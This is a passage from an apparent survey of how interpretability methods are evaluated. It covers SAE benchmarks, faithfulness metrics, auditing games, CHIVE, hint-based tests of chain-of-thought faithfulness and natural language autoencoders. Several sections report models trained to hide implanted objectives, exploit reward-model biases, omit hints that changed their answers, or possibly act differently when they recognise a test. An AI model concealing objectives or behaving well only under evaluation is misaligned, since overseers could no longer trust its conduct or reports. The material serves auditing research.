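| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did well, but for single features almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 while true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric couldn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. TPP had no relation to recovery at its usual setting of 10 features. It did better with 500, but it then also correlated with recovery (+0.71) on rare concepts that the SAEs had no room to learn, so the score probably reflected something else.

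SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at its usual setting of 10 features, even though it looks acceptable at that setting. Its correlation with the truth also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed details of the artificial data. A researcher with a real model does not know which version of the data the model resembles, so cannot tell whether a high SCR score indicates a good SAE.

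Chanin also tracked SAEs as they trained on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP both fell during training, which would suggest that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. This evidence is less direct than the results on artificial data, because Gemma's true features are unknown and an SAE could lose some of them late in training. But the two sets of results agree, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

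Even the better metrics were less reliable for small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each starting point. Papers on SAEs often claim progress from differences of about this size.

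Sparse probing's good result is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs with randomly fixed directions scored nearly as well on probing as fully trained ones. A metric can rank a varied set of trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still score a bad one too highly.

### Edited models as an answer key

Proxy metrics for written explanations need the same kind of test. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposes diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the higher score to whichever of two explanations is known to be more faithful. The paper compares real heat maps with random ones, but random text would not make a believable explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead edits the factual information stored in a language model.

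Suppose one copy of a model encodes Berlin as the capital of France, and another encodes London. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both will answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only for the first copy, and "No, because London is the capital" only for the second. The answers are identical and the explanations are equally absurd to a reader, so a metric can score the faithful one higher only by detecting something about the model.

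Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No metric scored significantly above chance (0.5) in all eight combinations of task and model. One metric replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer's score changes. On simple facts, it ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma. The most dependable metric, which rewords the reasoning, scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations, but significantly so in only five. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

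Some of the lowest scores come from metrics that only return pass or fail. One of these, which checks whether an explanation mentions a word inserted into the question, scored 0.000 throughout. It usually gives both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. If such a metric passed explanations at random with probability p, it would prefer the right one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so its chance baseline is lower than the 0.5 of a coin toss. In Zaman and Srivastava's evaluation, the pass-or-fail version of the test with dots scored 0.008 on simple facts with Qwen, compared with 0.824 for the version that measures the size of the change.

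The edits are the more serious weakness. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava stated the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They checked whether an edit had worked by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable for the model than the other one. The edits nearly always passed this test for simple facts, but they passed less than half the time for a task about analogies between cities and countries, where they had to override well-known capitals. If an edit failed, the answer key is wrong, and a metric would lose points for correctly describing the model. The results for analogies, which include both the highest score in the study and some of the lowest, are therefore hard to interpret. The results for simple facts are more trustworthy, and they still show metrics doing worse than chance.

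*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar failure with a weaker form of ground truth. It used labels of what two models had put into words to predict which model's written reasoning should score as more faithful. All of its metrics differed significantly between the models, but one scored the wrong model as more faithful.

### Whether the results carry over

The networks built for all these tests may lack what makes real networks hard to explain. A language model does thousands of things at once, with parts that share work and can substitute for each other, while an InterpBench network runs one short program. Researchers can get a more natural network by training it freely, but then they don't know what it has learned. Forcing it to learn a particular mechanism avoids that problem but may make the network unnatural.

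Khan and colleagues ran a small test of whether their benchmark results carry over to an ordinary language model. They used targeted experiments to work out the role of each component in a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, then ran their agents on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark by a narrow margin, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often assumed that a component was causing the answer because its output correlated with the answer. Such misleading correlations may be rare in the benchmark's small networks. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the agents, but the reversal is a good reason not to rely on the benchmark's ranking.

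A different worry about SynthSAEBench is that its artificial activations are built on the theory behind SAEs, in which each concept is a direction and an activation is a sum of a few of these directions. If real concepts have some other form, a perfect score would mean little. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes the benchmark a lower bound. When SAEs fail on language models, people often say this may be because the theory doesn't quite hold. In SynthSAEBench it holds exactly and SAEs still fail, so at least part of the problem must be in the SAEs or their training.

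They also argue that results on the benchmark transfer to language models, because it reproduces several known patterns, such as Matryoshka SAEs scoring well despite poor reconstructions. This is some evidence that the benchmark is realistic. But several of those patterns come from SAEBench, which includes the metrics that Chanin later advised against, so part of the agreement is with scores that may be wrong.

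Developers can also tune a method to a public benchmark such as InterpBench or SynthSAEBench, and the method may then score well by exploiting small gradients or a particular arrangement of family trees. Agents could reproduce memorized answers, so Khan and colleagues left out the best-known circuit in InterpBench. Testing on new variants gives some protection. For example, Chanin's changes to the data showed how erratic SCR was.

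A method's failure on an easy case with a known answer is still informative. Jonas and Kording ask why anyone should expect a method to work on a brain if it fails on a simple processor, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". This reasoning holds only if the constructed system is easier than the real one in every respect that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might depend on properties that only real networks have, and the small gradients in InterpBench may have made plain EAP look worse than it is.

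Unrealistic data are less of an excuse for the poor results of SAEs on SynthSAEBench, because the benchmark's data have the structure SAEs were designed to find. They are almost no excuse for SCR's failure, since a sound measure of quality should never score a perfect answer below an imperfect one. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. ACDC's success in networks with a few components does not show that it would find the right circuit among the many thousands of components in a language model. Researchers can test methods at that scale by training a hidden behaviour into a full-sized model, but then they know only the behaviour and not the mechanism that produces it.

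## Models with implanted behaviours, and behaviours nobody planted

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known, usually hidden, behaviour. In an auditing game, one team trains a model organism and another team investigates it without knowing what the behaviour is. The first team then compares the investigators' guesses with the behaviour it trained, regardless of how sensible the guesses sound. A tool is scored by its uplift, which is how much better investigators do with the tool than without it.

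Later work builds on a game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human raters during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that played found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting features from SAEs, which were among the tools used.

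This is encouraging, but we can't learn much about the benefit of any single tool from four teams and one model. The game is also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer cannot play again.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench solves the problem of repetition by using an AI agent as the investigator. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of hiding it.

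Transcript distillation implanted a behaviour by training the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, which described tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. When a prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4, the model behaves as the documents describe.

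Many of these models confessed to their implanted behaviours when asked, which would have made the behaviours too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained the models not to confess. They built an automated attacker to elicit confessions and used a language model to rewrite the replies without them. The milder form of training taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger form, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

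The researchers then tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed it more strongly than ordinary Llama did. The behaviour is therefore trusted ground truth, but the mechanism isn't, because nobody chose which weights or activations training would use to produce the behaviour. An investigator can correctly answer "it flatters users" without explaining how the model does so.

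The researchers don't know everything the models do, either. When they checked the investigators' transcripts for other odd behaviour, they found that some models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. An investigator who reported it would have been right about the model but scored nothing. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, in which an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

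### Which tools helped the investigator

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, a generous number, and it succeeded if another language model rated any of them as a match for the trained behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

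The most useful tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. User sampling has it write the user's message instead of its own reply. Prefilling lets the investigator supply the first words of the reply. Each of these tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a separate model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all at once.

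| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, did worse than the scaffolded tools. The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words they already make likely.

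The uplift from white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the milder hiding, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On transcript-trained models with the milder hiding, the two rates were about the same. On KTO models, white-box tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined transcripts with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

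SAEs did help in some games. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 games by chatting, and in 8 with an SAE, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. It did better with activation oracles, which led to 14 discoveries, and scaffolded prefilling, which led to 15.

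Winning the auditing game may reveal little about mechanism. The best result on document-trained models came from scaffolded text completion, which succeeded 86.6% of the time on those with the milder hiding. It probably worked because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write more of them when prompted to complete text. A real auditor should use this method, but it recovers the training data without showing what the network computes.

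A loss is no easier to interpret, because uplift measures a tool together with its user. An accurate explanation produces no uplift if the investigator can't turn it into a good question. In a model that hardcoded the answers to programming tests, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right answer. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might have asked better questions. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the way a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

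### When the model could simply have told us

A white-box tool may appear to succeed only because the investigator questioned the model too little. If a better prompt would have revealed the same behaviour, the tool saved some effort but provided nothing that required access to the model's internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training the model's own explanations as well as its behaviour.

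They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed its own rule, which depended on one to four of the facts. A third of the copies also learned to give their true reasons, another third learned to give confident false reasons based on facts the rule ignored, and the rest did not learn to give reasons. This answer key is more detailed than AuditBench's because it includes which facts matter and at what thresholds, but it still doesn't include how the network applies them.

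An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions in new cases. When the model gave true reasons, eliciting them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the reasons were false or missing, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked which facts drove the decision, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which facts were present and their values.

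They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's answer beyond what the investigator already has. If I is zero, even an ideal investigator gains nothing. If it is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. A tool can therefore describe a model's internals accurately and still give no uplift, if everything relevant in its output was already in the conversation.

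### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

AuditBench's results varied with the training method, but so did the strength of the behaviours, and a stronger behaviour is presumably easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difference in strength. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk with seven methods, adjusting the training until the versions showed it at nearly the same rate.

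How easily the tools exposed a quirk still varied widely. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks, and sometimes between base models. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

Models with implanted quirks are fairly consistently harder to interpret when the training is more realistic. Researchers usually add a quirk after a model's ordinary training is complete. Szablewski and colleagues also tried altering the data of an ordinary training stage, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. This is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model organism's replies were also harder to interpret, on average, than the original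 organisms. Activation oracles exposed the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. This may be because the usual training data has an odd style that leaves a detectable trace, which a model trained only on another's ordinary-sounding replies would not pick up.

These models have about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a hidden objective, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models. Even so, if changing the training recipe can more than halve a tool's success on the same behaviour, a result from one recipe is weak evidence of how well the tool will work on behaviours that arose in some other way.

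Training can also make an organism unrealistically hard to interpret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no reasons. These models achieved 85.7% of the original Gemma's score on a test of general conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from Gemma's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its success also correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge across 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, with a coefficient of 0.76.

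These are correlations, and the models also differ in other ways. They are still a reason to be cautious about Pando's negative result for the logit lens, which may be partly due to damaged models.

### Behaviours found in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, plant no behaviours, so they don't have to choose a training recipe. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour that a model already has and runs experiments to find out what causes it. It takes thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

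In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

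When the agent renamed the parameters `upper` and `lower` to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the script unchanged, the mistake fell from about 57% of responses to 1 of 30. With the original names, it was just as common when the function appeared without the surrounding script. Gemma probably relied on the names, which suggest a range, rather than on the arithmetic.

This is a good explanation, and the agent writes one like it for every investigation. But Karvonen and colleagues do not use the written explanations as the correct answers in their tests, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Even in this case, the agent's report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug. The evidence hardly refutes it, since the error rate fell from about 87% to 43% when the prompt explicitly asked for bugs.

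The labels come from the measurements instead. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Adding a comment explaining what the parameters do changed it by about 14 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The request to find bugs changed it by about 44 points, so a claim about it would be discarded.

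The gap between the thresholds reduces noise. With 30 responses per rate, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 points, so many borderline labels would be wrong without the gap. The researchers also reran the edits and dropped claims that did not hold up, claims about vague causes, and edits that changed several things at once. False claims are hard to spot because each comes from an idea the agent selected as worth testing.

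### No uplift from three tools

A second AI model then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the others it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a description in English. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

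| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters. It also did not change when the number of tool calls was varied, or after an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings. The researchers include inventors of activation oracles and of NLAs, so they had good reason to want the tools to work.

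In one conversation, the predictor used the NLA text but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function. The NLA text at that point was about famous streamers. Since xQc is one, the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. The NLA text might still have described the activation accurately, since a model can represent a streamer as famous while copying the name from somewhere else.

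As in this example, the tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the effect in a claim but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the NLA text produced for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and only three had a description that explicitly linked the cause to the effect. Vaguer clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but most of what they revealed was already visible in the conversation, and combining them with the predictor's own estimate improved its score by only 0.001.

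Karvonen and colleagues tested read-only tools and excluded steering and every other kind of intervention, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be able to run the experiment and see the answer, and one that could change activations could come close to doing so. This leaves out the kind of evidence that supported the claim about Dallas and Austin, where researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" inside Claude and got "Sacramento". The result therefore applies to reading activations, not to interpretability as a whole. It also does not show that the tools' explanations are unfaithful, since an accurate description has no uplift if it repeats what the conversation already reveals.

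Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All three tools read activations, but the link between cause and effect may be recoverable only from the weights or from circuits. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. The behaviours also all have causes that a clean edit to the prompt can isolate, so anyone with access to the model could find them without a tool. The researchers see their result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases where no such edit exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

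Explanations can also be tested against a model's behaviour before anyone reads them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model explain the decisions of AI players in a survival game. They derived predictions from each explanation, then checked them by editing the state of the game and running the player. Plain explanations scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions came true. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft raised this to 18%. Testing the draft's claims on the player and removing those that failed raised it to 46%. Part of that gain may come from the check resembling the final test, since both edit the game and run the player. The small effect of reflection fits the circularity argument, because a model rereading its own draft learns nothing new about the player.

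### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers use a simpler counterfactual experiment to test the reasons models give for their answers. They add a hint to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had acknowledged as few as 25% of such hints, and DeepSeek-R1 as few as 39%. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

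An acknowledgement rate doesn't penalise false attributions, so a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues found almost the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. They collected verdicts by two Qwen models on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. In half of the cases the opinion had changed the verdict, and in the other half the model would have agreed with the user anyway. When shown these cases and asked why the model had reached its verdict, Opus attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, so it was right half the time. Each explanation would have seemed reasonable to a reader.

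Opus did better when asked instead whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. For the smaller Qwen model, it answered yes in 67% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 12% of those where it had not.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a score that closes the loophole:

score = √(share of real influences detected × (1 − share of false alarms))

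The score is the geometric mean of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that always attributes its answer to the hint gets zero. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that lets another model predict what they would answer without the hint. On one set of logic questions, this training raised the share of real influences that a monitor detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the score would rise from about 0.34 to 0.92.

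Their headline gain on hints was 35 points. They also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", which gave a gain of 2 points. The two gains come from separate training runs and use different measures (the score above for hints, plain accuracy for the general changes), so they don't show a single score falling from 35 to 2. For two of the four datasets with general changes, the improvement came from the models' answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning. Training on one kind of change also did not carry over to the other.

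Even with these qualifications, the contrast suggests that learning to report the influence of a planted hint is much easier than learning to give faithful reasons in general. A hint is a single, conspicuous cause that the model can learn to look for. Hase and Potts also found that training helped far less with hints against an answer than with hints in favour of one.

A model's response to an ordinary prompt can depend on features that nobody would think to plant. Karvonen and colleagues asked a reasoning model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30. A test with planted hints would not have detected this effect of position, because the list contained no hint.

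Training models to predict how edits to ordinary prompts would change their own behaviour improved their predictions about planted hints. The training probably did not teach them to introspect, because a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well.

### Why the verdicts differ

Tools that had helped investigators find implanted behaviours did not help them find natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to narrow training, which tends to leave a concept active that doesn't fit the context. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, for example, an investigator can look at the concepts active just before the model replies and pick out the one that appears nowhere in the conversation. With `randomNum`, the cause was already visible. Learning that Gemma was representing "max" and "min" would not have helped an investigator, who still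 needed to know how those names affected the answer.

The tasks also differ, because an investigator in an auditing game has to come up with the right idea, for which a stray clue may be enough, while a predictor in CHIVE is given the idea in a claim and has to decide whether it is true. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that help is most needed with the first task, although interpretability tools are arguably meant for it. They took four explanations that researchers had found using NLAs, described only the behaviour to older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour and model, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four published cases are a small sample, and their descriptions may have hinted at the cause, but capable models seem better at listing causes than at telling which one is real.

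The contrast with auditing games is also weaker than it looks. In AuditBench, the only models on which white-box tools clearly outperformed chat were document-trained ones with the milder hiding. On the hardest models the tools gave almost no benefit, much as in CHIVE. Pando found no reliable benefit from SAEs even though its rules were artificial, and activation oracles lost most of their success on models that had learned a quirk by imitation. A simpler explanation for all these results is that reading activations works well only when training has left an obvious trace, whether or not somebody planted the behaviour.

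If that is right, the appropriate test depends on what the auditor is worried about. Someone who suspects that a third party has fine-tuned a model for a hidden purpose faces something like an auditing game, so a tool's record in those games is relevant. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model made a particular mistake should give more weight to CHIVE. A harmful objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training is not much like either case. Researchers could narrow this gap by testing tools on both tasks with the same models, including some that acquired their behaviour during an ordinary stage of training. That would show whether the tools fail on natural behaviours because nobody planted them, or because the investigator has to explain a cause instead of spotting something out of place.

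## A detailed case of explanations written in fluent English

NLA descriptions are ordinary prose, so anyone can read them, and it is tempting to judge them by how plausible they sound. The reconstruction score that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in training is computed without a human reader. The main dispute about NLAs is whether a high score is evidence that a description is true.

### From an activation to text and back

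The method needs a target model, whose weights stay fixed, and one layer of it, usually about two-thirds of the way through. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run some text through the target model and record the activation h at one position, rescaled to length 1.
2. They insert h into a prompt for a second copy of the model, the verbaliser, at a point where the embedding of a word would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
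3. A third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description, without the original text, and outputs a guess ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to small errors.

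Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure as the explained variance of an SAE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score depends on how varied the activations are. On web text, an NLA can score fairly well by distinguishing recipes from legal documents. But when researchers varied only the price of a can of soup in a maths problem, the public NLAs for three open models reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess.

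### Why the descriptions are readable

The loss compares two vectors and does not measure what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in this objective" requires the description to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose.

They prevented this in two ways. Before the main training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser when its next-word probabilities differed from those it gave after this first stage. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler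 divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The English is fluent because the researchers trained for fluency. Claude wrote the summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what the activations should represent. An NLA therefore starts from the same kind of expectation that a human reader uses to judge an explanation. The main training can correct these guesses, but only where doing so lowers the reconstruction error.

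The verbaliser and reconstructor could still have used a private code hidden in normal-looking English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the words' ordinary meaning carries most of the information. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because translation preserves the meaning of false sentences too.

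### Edits, discoveries and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude's rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time by reconstructing activations from the old and new descriptions and adding the difference to Claude's own activation. The new description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting vector, Claude gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something Claude used. But the behaviour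 was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief about rewards.

NLA text has also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm without it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared, as if Claude had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples. Only retraining without these examples could prove that they caused the problem, but an NLA that helps researchers decide where to look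 is useful even if many of its other claims are false.

For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of the NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually on topic. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than for single claims.

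Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference gave reason to expect a gradual decline.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The researchers also gave NLAs to an AI agent in an auditing game. The agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the known biases of reward models and conceals this. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

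This is a real improvement on a question with a known answer, although the agents still failed in most attempts. The choice of layer makes it harder to predict what would happen in an ordinary audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor who does not already know what the model is hiding would not know which layer to choose.

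The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the hidden motive. A correct description might have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. This matters if an auditor reports that the model was thinking about the motive at a particular moment, but not if the auditor only wants to find the motive.

### A belief that nobody can observe

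Safety researchers want to know whether a model behaves well in a test because it suspects a test. Nobody can observe such a belief, so there is no ground truth for NLA text that attributes one to Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that ought to strengthen or weaken the belief. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found a sign of awareness in any of them. They then made three comparisons:

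- They compared tests with real use. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.
- They added or subtracted a steering vector, computed by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that did not. The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like everyday requests. The rate fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

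In several of the evaluations with raised rates, Claude never mentioned being tested, so the NLA text was not just repeating Claude's words. But the rates are not probabilities that Claude believed it was being tested. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance of showing awareness, about 16% of transcripts would contain at least one such description. In a blackmail test, the rate from NLA text was lower than the rate at which Claude voiced its suspicion.

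Šekrst and Geld object that these comparisons show only that something in Claude's activations differs between tests and real use. It might represent an artificial-sounding prompt or the format of a benchmark, and it would still respond to the changes in the same way. Their objection seems right. The steering vector is closest to the claimed belief because it comes from a statement about testing, but an activation that only represented testing as a topic could respond to it too.

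### Training from false descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested what happens when the initial summaries are bad guesses. The researchers trained one NLA from normal summaries. For another, they asked Claude to identify the relevant features of each text and then write something related but false. For example, Claude wrote about a text on Latin American textile art that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The main training was the same for both NLAs.

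| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| FVE after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

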